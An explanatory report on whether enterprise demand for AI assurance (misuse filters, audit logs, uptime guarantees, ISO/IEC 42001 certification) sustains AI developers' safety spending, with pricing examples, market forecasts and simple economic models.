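# Enterprise demand for AI assurance and whether it protects safety spending

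## AI assurance and the claim that customers protect safety spending

AI assurance is the evidence and services a seller uses to show a buyer that an AI system works as promised and stays under control. It includes tests, audits, logs and certificates. According to an Imperial College London report on AI security, an assurer checks that a system does everything its maker says it will and nothing it should not, fits the values of the organisation using it, and is used lawfully in that setting. Buyers want assurance because they answer to their customers and regulators when a system fails, and few of them can examine an AI model themselves.

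Four parties take part. A developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains a model and sells access to it. A buyer is a business or public body that pays to use it. An outside assurer examines the system, or the company that runs it, and writes a report or issues a certificate. An insurer pays for certain losses in return for a premium. It first decides whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting. It may also write an exclusion into the policy to remove a kind of loss from the cover.

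Buyers mostly want safeguards from the developer, meaning controls that prevent or detect harm from a system in use, and proof that the safeguards work. One such control is misuse filtering, in which software automatically screens requests and answers and blocks or flags the harmful ones. An audit trail is a stored record of what users asked a system and what it did, so that someone can check it later. Many buyers also want zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store their requests and answers. This can conflict with the demand for safeguards, because a developer that stores nothing has trouble spotting misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a safeguard that the company redesigned with more than 100 customers because of this conflict.

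A procurement requirement is a condition that a seller must meet before a buyer will sign a contract. A common one is certification under a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor certifies how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its product performs.

### Where the money goes

Buyers do part of their spending on AI risk internally, paying staff to review outputs and buying software that logs what employees and AI agents do. Some of the money goes to outside assurers. The UK had over 524 assurance companies in 2024, in a market worth about £1.01 billion, according to figures reported by the law firm Burges Salmon. The rest reaches the developer through the price of the model. This last channel is large, since business customers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's $47 billion in annualised revenue in mid-2026, according to PitchBook (2026). Only this channel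 can pay for a developer's safety work directly. Audit fees go to the auditor, although an audit may lead a developer to fix something beforehand.

A formal model of these payments appears in Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, and everyone maximises profit:

- Buyer's profit = sales − production costs − safety-related costs − access fee − the buyer's own safety investment
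- Developer's profit = all access fees − cost of running the model − the developer's safety investment

Safety-related costs are the reputational damage or penalties a buyer faces after accidents. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancelled booking. In the basic model, the developer bears none of these costs but still invests in safety, because a safer AI model is worth more to the agency, and the two then bargain over the gain.

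The developer's share of that gain depends on its bargaining power. Under a flat subscription fee, a developer with half the bargaining power collects 50 cents of every dollar that its safety work brings a buyer. A single round of safety training serves all customers, which raises investment, but the developer may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profits. Buyers would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they don't because each negotiates alone.

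Tsoy also finds that buyers invest less in safety when the developer invests more. A large budget for controls at a bank or hospital is therefore weak evidence that developers profit from safety, because the buyer may be making up for safety work the developer didn't do.

### The claim in four premises

The argument that customers protect safety spending needs all of the following to be true:

1. Buyers pay for assurance.
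2. What they pay for overlaps with what makes AI systems safer.
3. They go on paying in a downturn.
4. The payment sustains the developer's own safeguard work.

The fullest case for market pressure of this kind comes from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*. They argue that uncertainty about risk holds businesses back from adopting AI, so a developer that reduces the uncertainty wins contracts, capital and better terms, and its competitors follow. Insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence are the four mechanisms they examine. They value an AI project as its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

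RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return may vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. If a project should return $10m with a standard deviation of $4m, and λ is 0.5, it is worth $8m to the buyer. If honest assurance halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $9m, so the buyer should pay up to $1m for the assurance even though the model is no more capable. Tomei and colleagues add that λ is low during periods of hype. If a downturn makes buyers more cautious, the formula implies that they will value assurance more, but it doesn't account for whether they will still have the budget.

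Tomei and colleagues also suggest that market incentives could bring more money into safety research. They calculate that 1% of the roughly $33 trillion held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds would come to $330 billion, against the $46m that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy allocated to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two sums are not comparable, but the sums are even less comparable than that concession suggests. The $330 billion is investors' capital, not revenue from customers, and a dollar invested in a careful company does not become a dollar of safety research. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

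Anthropic's executives make the commercial case more simply. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said at a student event covered in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. A Fortune profile of the company has a passage headed "Safety leads to sales". These executives are describing a product they sell, and they have qualified the claim. Amodei acknowledged that customers want new models sooner than the company thinks responsible. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profit, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

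One doubt about the claim is whether customers will pay for AI assurance at all. BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes UK demand for assurance as weak because many buyers do not fully understand the risks of AI or the value of assurance. Outside assurers also have limited access to the models and data they would need for an independent check. The British government's technology department, DSIT, accepts in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* that such problems limit both the size and the quality of the market. For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that businesses will prefer audited models if the audits provide useful information and the businesses bear risks that no insurer covers. However, it calls demand from business customers uncertain and treats legal mandates as a hedge in case markets prove too weak. Markets may be too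 weak partly because some harms fall on people outside the sale, whose losses are not reflected in the price.

What buyers want only partly overlaps with what makes AI safer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts research areas by how well they fit a company's incentives. Some fit easily because they make products more useful. Research on the safety of multiple AI systems acting together fits badly because it is hard to tell whose system caused a failure, and the long-term, foundational work that the review classes as "safety by design" may conflict with shorter-term priorities. Much of this is long-horizon alignment research, which aims to keep future, more capable systems safe and on which no current product depends. Tsoy's model does not include catastrophic risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises the concern that a company may avoid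 studying or publicising failures in products already on sale because the findings could hurt adoption.

Customers can also push against safeguards. A filter that blocks a doctor's legitimate question wastes the doctor's time, and developers compete to reduce such interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with its new models, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Either a more accurate filter or a looser one would produce such figures.

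There is little theory about downturns, but Tsoy's equations imply that, while buyers still do some safety training of their own, the total amount of safety training in use rises and falls with the size of the market. It is proportional to M^(1/(1+β)), where M is market size and β is how quickly accidents become rarer as training data grows. With β equal to 1, a market half the size supports about 29% less safety training. Buyers cut their own training first, and the developer's investment holds steady as long as it can still save them training costs. It shrinks with the market only after buyers have stopped training altogether. This is modest support for the claim that customers protect safety spending, because the model leaves out recessions, cash shortages and impatient managers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives favour short-term revenue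 growth over long-term safety.

### A test for the commercial floor

The commercial floor is the level of safety spending below which a developer would lose more profit from customers than it saved. For a single safeguard the test is:

revenue that depends on the safeguard × profit margin > cost of the safeguard

A hypothetical developer has $1,000m a year in revenue from business customers. Customers who supply 5% of that revenue, or $50m, will leave if the developer loses a certain certificate. At a 50% margin, $25m of profit is at stake. The certificate programme costs $2m a year, so dropping it would lose the developer far more than it saved. If revenue halved and the same share still depended on the certificate, the profit at stake would be $12.5m, still well above the programme's cost. Revenue would have to fall by 92% before the developer broke even by dropping the programme.

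The same developer employs a research team that costs $100m a year, and no contract depends on the team's work. Cutting the team would put no profit from customers at risk, in good years or bad, so customers give it no protection. At the same margin, the profit at risk would equal the team's cost only if buyers representing $200m of revenue, a fifth of the total, made the research a condition of staying.

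The developer in this example would rationally pay up to $25m to keep the certificate, but it only has to spend the $2m that the cheapest acceptable programme costs. If an auditor would grant the same certificate to a $1m programme, that floor would drop to $1m. Customer demand therefore protects spending only on what customers can check, and only up to the lowest amount that satisfies them.

Revenue depends on a safeguard only if the buyer would leave or spend less without it, and a buyer may stay if other suppliers have dropped the same safeguard. The margin on that revenue should subtract only the costs that disappear with the customer. A company's overall operating margin is usually lower because it also subtracts costs such as salaries and research, which continue when one customer leaves. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg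 figure cited by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even at that margin, the hypothetical certificate would protect $5.5m of profit.

A safeguard can also reduce revenue. If an overly strict filter drives away business worth 1% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, the developer loses $5m of profit a year on top of the cost of running the filter. It then has a commercial reason to loosen or remove the filter, unless other customers would leave in response.

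### Law, grants and mission

A developer may keep spending on safety for reasons unrelated to this test, such as a legal duty, which binds it whether or not any customer cares. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes one such duty, compulsory insurance against catastrophes, with insurers enforcing minimum safeguards. The insurers are private companies, but the law creates the demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audits into their procurement rules. Revenue won on those terms does count towards the floor, because a developer could refuse them by giving up the sale.

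Grants from donors such as Open Philanthropy pay for work that no customer has ordered. This funding lasts as long as the donors are willing and able to provide it.

A company's stated mission is the hardest of these to separate from customer demand, because the company also advertises it to customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. Such a board could keep the $100m research team in a bad year even if no customer contract depended on it.

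Observers disagree about how firmly a company's mission holds. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. After Anthropic amended a core safety commitment, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

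## What companies pay for filters, audit logs, reliability and governance software

Market forecasts and sellers' price lists show roughly how much buyers pay for AI assurance. Gartner (2026), which sells technology research and advice, forecast in August that worldwide spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% from 2025. It expects $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast covers software that protects AI systems from attack, controls how employees use them and helps companies comply with the law.

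| Segment | What the software does | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protects AI applications against attacks | $508m | $851m |
| AI usage control | Limits which AI tools employees use and what data they enter | $433m | $749m |
| AI governance platforms | Keep an inventory of a company's AI systems, enforce its policies and collect evidence for auditors | $275m | $462m |
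| AI gateways | Send all requests to AI models through one controlled point | $251m | $429m |
| Other | Not broken down | $1,368m | $2,292m |
| Total | | $2,835m | $4,783m |

Nearly half of the total falls under "other", so the named segments describe only about half of the market.

These sums are tiny beside total spending on AI, which Gartner (2026) forecast in May at $2.59 trillion for 2026. Spending on securing AI is about 0.11% of that total, but 55% of the total pays for infrastructure such as chips and servers, which technology companies mostly buy for themselves. A fairer comparison is with what customers spend on AI models and the platforms for building with them, which Gartner (2026) forecast in July at $64.3 billion for 2026. Spending on securing AI equals about 4.4% of that amount.

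Most of this money probably goes to software and security companies, not to model developers. Gartner says startups are competing in application security and usage control, while established vendors lead in governance platforms and gateways. It expects larger cybersecurity companies to buy many of the startups.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecast $492 million of spending on AI governance in 2026, 79% more than the $275 million for governance platforms in Gartner's August table. Gartner doesn't explain the gap in either release. The February figure may include services as well as software, but Gartner doesn't define it there.

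The two forecasts also imply very different growth rates. In February, Gartner predicted that spending on governance platforms would rise from $492 million to $1 billion in 2030, which works out to about 19% a year. In August, it expected that spending to grow by 68% in 2027 alone.

Gartner sells advice to both buyers and vendors of this software, who have more reason to pay for advice about a large, urgent and fast-growing market. That is a reason not to rely on its forecasts without other evidence, though it doesn't prove they are inflated. The same caution applies to a Gartner survey of 360 organisations, in which those with a governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI highly effectively. Organisations that already take governance seriously are more likely to buy a platform, so the survey doesn't show that the software works.

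Gartner's categories seem to miss a lot of spending on AI models. In July it forecast that customers worldwide would spend $28.3 billion on generative AI models in 2026, but Anthropic alone had reached $47 billion in annualised revenue by the middle of the year. Gartner may count subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools as software instead, and Anthropic's revenue was lower at the start of the year. If the forecast does undercount spending on models, the share that goes to securing AI is even smaller than 4.4%.

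The figures also leave out much of what buyers spend on assurance. The UK assurance market, estimated at £1.01 billion in 2024, seems too large a share of Gartner's worldwide forecast of $2.8 billion for 2026, so the two estimates probably count different things. Gartner's forecast covers software but excludes the staff who review AI outputs and probably most audit and certification fees. It is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which suggests that buyers spend a few billion dollars a year on this software, a small fraction of what they spend on AI itself.

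### What misuse filters cost

Price lists are firmer evidence than forecasts because a buyer can place an order at the listed price. The large cloud companies sell filters as separate products. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, charges by the "text unit", a block of up to 1,000 characters. These are its prices per 1,000 text units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*:

- Filter for harmful content: $0.15
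- Filter for topics that the buyer has banned: $0.15
- Filter for personal information: $0.10
- Check that an answer matches its source documents: $0.10
- Check of an answer against a set of formal rules: $0.17 per set
- Filter for a list of forbidden words: free

Microsoft also charges per block of 1,000 characters and offers a free tier of 5,000 blocks a month, according to its *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*. The standard price is $0.38 per 1,000 blocks, according to *AI Content Safety*, a guide from the cloud cost management company Turbo360.

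Google sells a filter that looks for harmful content, leaks of personal data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model inside a message or document. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, the filter costs $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month. A token is a fragment of text that AI models read and write, and averages roughly four characters in English. Google also includes the filter in subscriptions to its Gemini Enterprise app.

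OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation filter, which scores text and images for categories such as hate, self-harm, violence and advice on committing crimes. The filter doesn't block anything by itself, so companies have to write their own software to act on the scores. OpenAI has also released two open-weight filter models, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B, which anyone can download and run without paying OpenAI. A company that doesn't want to run its own servers can use the smaller one through AWS for $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million tokens written.

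Filter prices have fallen steeply. Microsoft has halved the price of its filter since launching it at $0.75 per 1,000 blocks (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*). In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its content filter by 80% and that of its banned-topics filter by 85% (AWS, 2024, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*), which means they had cost $0.75 and $1. AWS still charges more on its separate European site, where the content filter costs about €0.26 per 1,000 text units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*).

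Falling prices make it easier for a buyer to keep a filter in a bad year. They also reduce what sellers earn per message, and because a free alternative is available, sellers have little room to raise prices again.

Businesses often buy these filters from a company that didn't develop the model. AWS and Google both sell filters that work with other companies' models, so a business can use Claude and pay Google to screen it. Model developers don't charge separately for their own misuse filtering.

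### The bill for a million chatbot messages

AWS gives the example of a customer support chatbot that receives questions of 200 characters and writes answers of 1,500 characters. A question takes up one text unit and an answer takes up two. The business uses both the content filter and the banned-topics filter. For a million questions and answers a month:

Filter bill = 1,000,000 × 3 text units × ($0.15 + $0.15) ÷ 1,000 = $900

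At four characters per token, the model reads 50 tokens and writes 375 for each question. GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to OpenAI:

Model bill = (50 million × $2 + 375 million × $10) ÷ 1 million = $3,850

The filters therefore add 23% to the cost of the model. This percentage varies widely with the filter and model. The next table compares the cost of three filters with the bills for OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna, mid-priced Sol and expensive Astra.

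| Filter | Monthly filter bill | Share of Luna bill ($193) | Share of Sol bill ($3,850) | Share of Astra bill ($19,250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, two filters | $900 | 468% | 23% | 4.7% |
| Microsoft, one check | $1,140 | 592% | 30% | 5.9% |
| Google | $42 | 22% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A filter costs the same whichever model it screens. Even Microsoft's filter adds little to the cost of an expensive model, but AWS's filters cost almost five times as much as the cheapest model, so a manager looking for savings would notice them first. Instead of removing filters altogether, the manager could switch to a cheaper one, such as the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. It would cost about $85 a month on AWS, assuming the business attaches 500 tokens of its own rules to each check and the filter writes 100 tokens in reply.

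Real chatbots usually send the model more text than the customer typed, including instructions and earlier messages. An extra 1,000 tokens per question would raise the Sol bill to $5,850. If the business still screened only the new question and the answer, AWS's filters would add 15% instead of 23%.

Google Cloud plans to double the price of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model on 1 January 2027, when an introductory offer ends. The chatbot's model bill would rise from $1,444 to $2,888 a month, while the bill for Google's filter would stay at $42.

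A business can also cut its filter bill by checking less. Turbo360 advises customers to store the results for repeated messages, shorten long texts before screening them, and check for made-up answers only where mistakes matter most. It also suggests not screening prompts that come entirely from the company's own software. Storing results saves money and barely reduces safety. Shortening texts is riskier, because the unscreened part may contain harmful material. Not screening internal prompts is also riskier if the software copies in a web page or document that contains an attacker's instructions.

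Payments for filters would also fall in a downturn, even if no company decided to cut them, because sellers charge by the amount of text filtered. A chatbot with half as many customers generates half the filter revenue.

### Audit logs and control over data

Anthropic includes audit logs, control over how long it stores data, and the Compliance API in its Enterprise plan but not in its cheaper Team plan. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the Compliance API lets a company retrieve its employees' chats, files and activity records. Enterprise customers can also hold their own encryption keys. The plan requires at least 20 seats, or 50 for customers who buy through a salesperson.

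The price of the logs is hard to isolate. A standard Team seat costs $20 a month on an annual contract, according to Anthropic. An Enterprise seat also costs $20 a month, according to Morph, a company that sells coding tools. A Team seat includes some use, whereas Enterprise customers pay separately for every token. Morph cites Anthropic's figure of $13 in average Claude Code spending per developer per active day. At that rate, a developer who used it 15 days a month would cost $195 on top of the $20 seat. The extra cost of moving to Enterprise depends on how much of that use the Team plan would have covered.

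An upgrade to the Enterprise plan doesn't prove that a buyer wanted audit logs. The Team plan allows at most 150 seats, according to Morph, so a larger organisation that wants everyone on one plan has to buy Enterprise whether or not it wants the logs. Others may upgrade for the encryption keys or the version of the service that meets US rules on health data.

This revenue reaches the developer, unlike money spent on AWS's filters. If a bank would refuse to use Claude without an audit trail, Anthropic would lose the bank's whole account if it removed the feature, including what the bank spends on tokens. Keeping logs is also cheap relative to that revenue. Under the test for the commercial floor, customer demand protects audit logs well, although the logs mainly record what users did and don't make the model safer.

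Controls over where a developer processes data have a clearer price. OpenAI charges 10% more for its newer models to process customers' data in a particular region. It adds the same amount for service that meets FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Anthropic also charges 10% extra to process requests only in the United States.

A customer who chooses one of these options gets the same model and pays more for a control, which is good evidence of willingness to pay. Regional processing would add $385 a month to the cost of the chatbot running on Sol. However, the customer is paying for privacy and legal compliance, and changing where the model runs doesn't make it less likely to give dangerous advice.

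### Speed and guaranteed uptime

Buyers can pay much larger premiums for speed and reliability. OpenAI's Fast mode costs twice the standard rate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI commits to keeping the service available 99.9% of the time in *Fast mode for API Customers*. Fast mode would double the chatbot's model bill on Sol to $7,700, and the extra $3,850 is more than four times the cost of AWS's two filters.

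OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists the standard service as available 99.5% of the time. Over a 30-day month, 99.5% availability allows 3.6 hours of downtime, while 99.9% allows about 43 minutes. A bank whose payment system depends on the model may gladly pay for the extra three hours of service. OpenAI also sells reserved capacity through Scale Tier. For GPT-5.5, a unit that handles 50,000 tokens a minute costs $750 a day with a 30-day minimum, or at least $22,500.

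Much of the premium may be for speed rather than reliability. OpenAI advertises Fast mode as up to 2.5 times faster on one of its models, and Anthropic also charges double for a faster version of Claude Opus 5.5. On AWS, priority service costs 75% more than standard for many models. Anthropic used to sell a Priority Tier with a target of 99.5% uptime but no longer accepts new commitments.

This kind of reliability is assurance in the sense that the seller promises a working system and can be held to that promise. It has very little to do with preventing harm, since a model that answers every request within a second can still help someone commit fraud.

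### What buyers favour when budgets tighten

List prices show what sellers ask, but not how many buyers pay it. OpenAI doesn't publish how many customers choose Fast mode, and large customers often negotiate. Anthropic, for example, offers discounts to Enterprise customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Surveys are also limited, because managers can say that safety matters without ever paying extra for it. Buyers' invoices would be the most convincing evidence, especially from a year when they were cutting other costs.

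In 2026 many businesses began to question what they spend on AI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described sticker shock among companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cost of AI "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey measured disappointment with savings, which does not necessarily lead companies to reduce their budgets.

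The weakest evidence in the Axios article is a consultant's account of a client accidentally spending half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. That one customer would have made up about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the time.

In July, Gartner analyst Arunasree Cheparthi said that under this pressure spending was moving towards providers who could show clear value in "cost, latency, performance and reliability", and that buyers also favoured providers that helped them test models and track their use. Gartner's account doesn't mention safety, but it is an analyst's judgement about the market, not a survey in which buyers ranked safety against price.

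Some tools that save money also support assurance. To find out which team is wasting tokens, a company needs a record of who used which model and how much, which is also part of an audit trail. Finance departments only need token counts, though, so the record may omit the conversations that someone investigating a harmful answer would need. Cheparthi expects the long-term winners to be platforms that monitor performance and enforce company policy as well as control costs, so a buyer may get some safeguards in a product it bought to save money.

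Buyers are scrutinizing AI costs, but spending has not fallen so far. Gartner expects spending on models and platforms to grow by 63% in 2026, and spending on securing AI to grow by 83%. By its figures, security spending would rise from 3.9% of spending on models and platforms in 2025 to 4.4% in 2026. This suggests that buyers don't cut assurance first when they start watching costs. The figures are weak evidence of what buyers would do if their AI budgets shrank.

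Cost pressure could still reduce developers' safety budgets while buyers keep paying for assurance. Matt Rogers, who runs the recycling company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential", and that some open models were just as good. Running the support chatbot on the open-weight model DeepSeek v3.2 would cost about $725 a month on AWS. Adding AWS's two filters would bring the total to $1,625, 58% less than the $3,850 the business paid for GPT-6 Sol without filters. AWS would still collect $900 for filtering, but OpenAI would lose the full $3,850, including whatever part of it had funded safety work.

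## ISO/IEC 42001 certification: cost, buyers' requirements and what it proves

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing how an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body IEC published it in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate hires an outside certifier to audit it. An AI seller therefore pays for this assurance itself and hopes to recover the cost by winning contracts.

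### What a company has to do

The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals and check that it meets them. It applies to the organisation as a whole and doesn't look at the details of specific AI applications, according to Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from Denmark's standards body. A company that sells software for screening job applications would go through roughly these steps:

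1. The company decides which products, offices and staff the certificate will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
2. Staff assess the risks, such as the software rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and decide how to treat each one.
3. They carry out a separate impact assessment of the consequences for applicants, for groups of people and for society.
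4. The company compares its plans with the 38 controls in Annex A of the standard. In a "statement of applicability" it records which controls it uses and why it leaves any out.
5. It runs the controls and keeps records. Internal auditors check the results, senior managers review them, and the company corrects what went wrong.

AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, lists many of the Annex A controls in a comparison with its own framework. One gives employees a way to report concerns. Others cover documenting the data, tools and computing power behind a system, assessing its effects on individuals and society, and setting objectives for responsible development.

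Most of these controls require a company to have a process. The screening company must assess the software's effects on applicants and document what it finds, but the controls let it set its own limit on how often the software may reject good candidates.

### The audit cycle

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and follow both standards. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of these rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

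The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents, judge whether it is ready for stage 2 and write a report. In stage 2, they check whether the management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and examine a sample of records. At the closing meeting, they must tell the company that relying on a sample leaves some uncertainty.

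If the auditors find a major failure to meet the standard, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor failure, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan to fix it. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and for a recertification audit in the third. Each surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Between visits, the company must promptly tell the certifier about changes that could affect its ability to meet the standard, such as the loss of key managers or technical staff.

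### How certifiers calculate audit days

The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people work on AI within the certificate's scope and on what the company does with AI. Sensiba, a firm that sells these audits, gives the following numbers of auditor days, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. A "producer" is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products.

| People working on AI | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
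|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time job, and contractors count too. Suppose the screening company has 20 engineers who work only on AI, 40 other employees who spend a quarter of their time on it, and five full-time contractors:

AI headcount = 20 + (40 × 0.25) + 5 = 35

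As a producer, the company would need 8.5 auditor days for the initial audit. With two surveillance audits, the total before recertification is:

8.5 + 2 × (8.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 14.2 auditor days

The certifier can adjust the starting figure. ISO's (2025) final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 has a section on adjustment factors and separate rules for companies with several sites.

Audit time grows much more slowly than the workforce. A producer with ten people gets five auditor days, or about four hours per person, while one with 175 people gets 13 days, or about 36 minutes each. Auditors at a large company therefore depend more on the sample they choose.

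### Why quotes range from £8,000 to $650,000

Consultants and certifiers quote from about £8,000 to $650,000 for certification. They sell the service, so their figures are partly advertising. A low price attracts customers, and a high estimate of the work can make a package of software and advice look like a bargain.

The quotes also cover different things. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, estimates £2,000–£6,000 for stage 1 of the audit and £3,000–£15,000 for stage 2. It adds that audit fees typically make up 30–40% of the total cost. Together these figures imply a total of between £12,500 and £70,000:

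- Lowest total = £5,000 ÷ 0.40 = £12,500
- Highest total = £21,000 ÷ 0.30 = £70,000

An £8,000 quote therefore probably covers little more than the audit of a small company. A $650,000 quote must include much more than an audit of the size Sensiba describes. Even the longest initial audit in its table, at 17.5 days, would cost only $52,500 at a hypothetical $3,000 a day. Unless the company were much larger, the rest would have to be for consultants, software and employees' time.

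Companies already certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, can save money. A certifier may combine the two audits and accept shared documents, provided the AI parts are easy to identify.

Most of a company's outside spending on certification goes to certifiers, consultants and sellers of governance software. The company's own staff also spend time on impact assessments, records and corrections. This internal work is the part most likely to make a product safer, but companies rarely publish its cost separately.

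Even the highest quote, $650,000, is tiny for a large developer, at about 0.0014% of Anthropic's $47 billion in annualised revenue. At a 50% profit margin, a developer recovers the cost if the certificate prevents the loss of $1.3 million in revenue. The decision would be harder for a start-up with $2 million in sales, because the same bill would be about a third of its revenue.

### How many companies have a certificate

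Few companies appear to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In April 2026 BSI (2026), a British standards body that also certifies companies, said only a small number of organisations had one. The Malaysian technology company Aventra put the number at fewer than 400 worldwide in October, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026). Aventra gave no source for the figure, and a low number makes the certificate it was announcing look more impressive.

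ISO's yearly survey of certificates doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2024 edition, according to a summary by Global STD (2025). It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. If Aventra's figure is roughly right, there is about one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 240 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

Large developers were among the early adopters. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024, and its auditors reported no findings at the first surveillance audit a year later. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, an investment research page, also lists Microsoft as certified for its Copilot assistant. These first certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the certifiers worked without the final version of its AI-specific rules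 for certifiers.

A certificate may cover only some of a company's AI products, so a buyer has to check which ones. The certificate AWS announced in 2024 covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe.

### Who asks for it

Some buyers may require the certificate, while others accept it as one kind of proof or prefer suppliers that have it. These differences determine how much the certificate adds to the commercial floor under safety spending.

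Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent proof that it meets Section K, the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements. The supplier can submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or pay an assessor to check it against Section K. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks a contract until the supplier has "green" status. The rules apply to companies that provide large language models and to those that install or run AI systems for Microsoft.

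Microsoft therefore requires an independent check but not this certificate. It may once have been stricter. Schellman, an audit firm, reported that version 10 of the requirements would make the certificate mandatory for suppliers with sensitive uses of AI, such as systems with legal or psychological effects on people. Version 12, from March 2026, offers both options to all AI suppliers. It has 63 requirements, down from 67, mainly because Microsoft merged or refined those on AI, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026).

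A supplier that sells only to Microsoft would presumably choose the cheaper option. One with many customers may prefer the certificate because it can show the same document to all of them. Microsoft's rule protects spending on some outside check, but a supplier could drop its certificate without losing Microsoft's business.

A supplier that chooses an assessor must fix every problem before it submits the assessor's letter to Microsoft, so Microsoft can't tell from the letter whether the assessor found one problem or fifty.

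The evidence that other buyers require the certificate is much weaker. Aventra claims that its certificate lets customers skip months-long supplier reviews, but this is a sales pitch, and a cautious buyer could still do its own review. The commercial pressure to obtain older forms of assurance is better established. The business magazine Inc. reports that meeting standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 (an accountant's report on a company's security controls) can decide who wins a contract with a large company or government.

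No public dataset appears to show how often tenders mention ISO/IEC 42001. If only about 400 organisations hold a certificate, a buyer that insisted on one would exclude most of its possible suppliers. Many buyers probably treat certification as an advantage rather than a requirement for now. That could change quickly if certificates become common, because requiring one would then exclude far fewer suppliers.

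### Processes, not model behaviour

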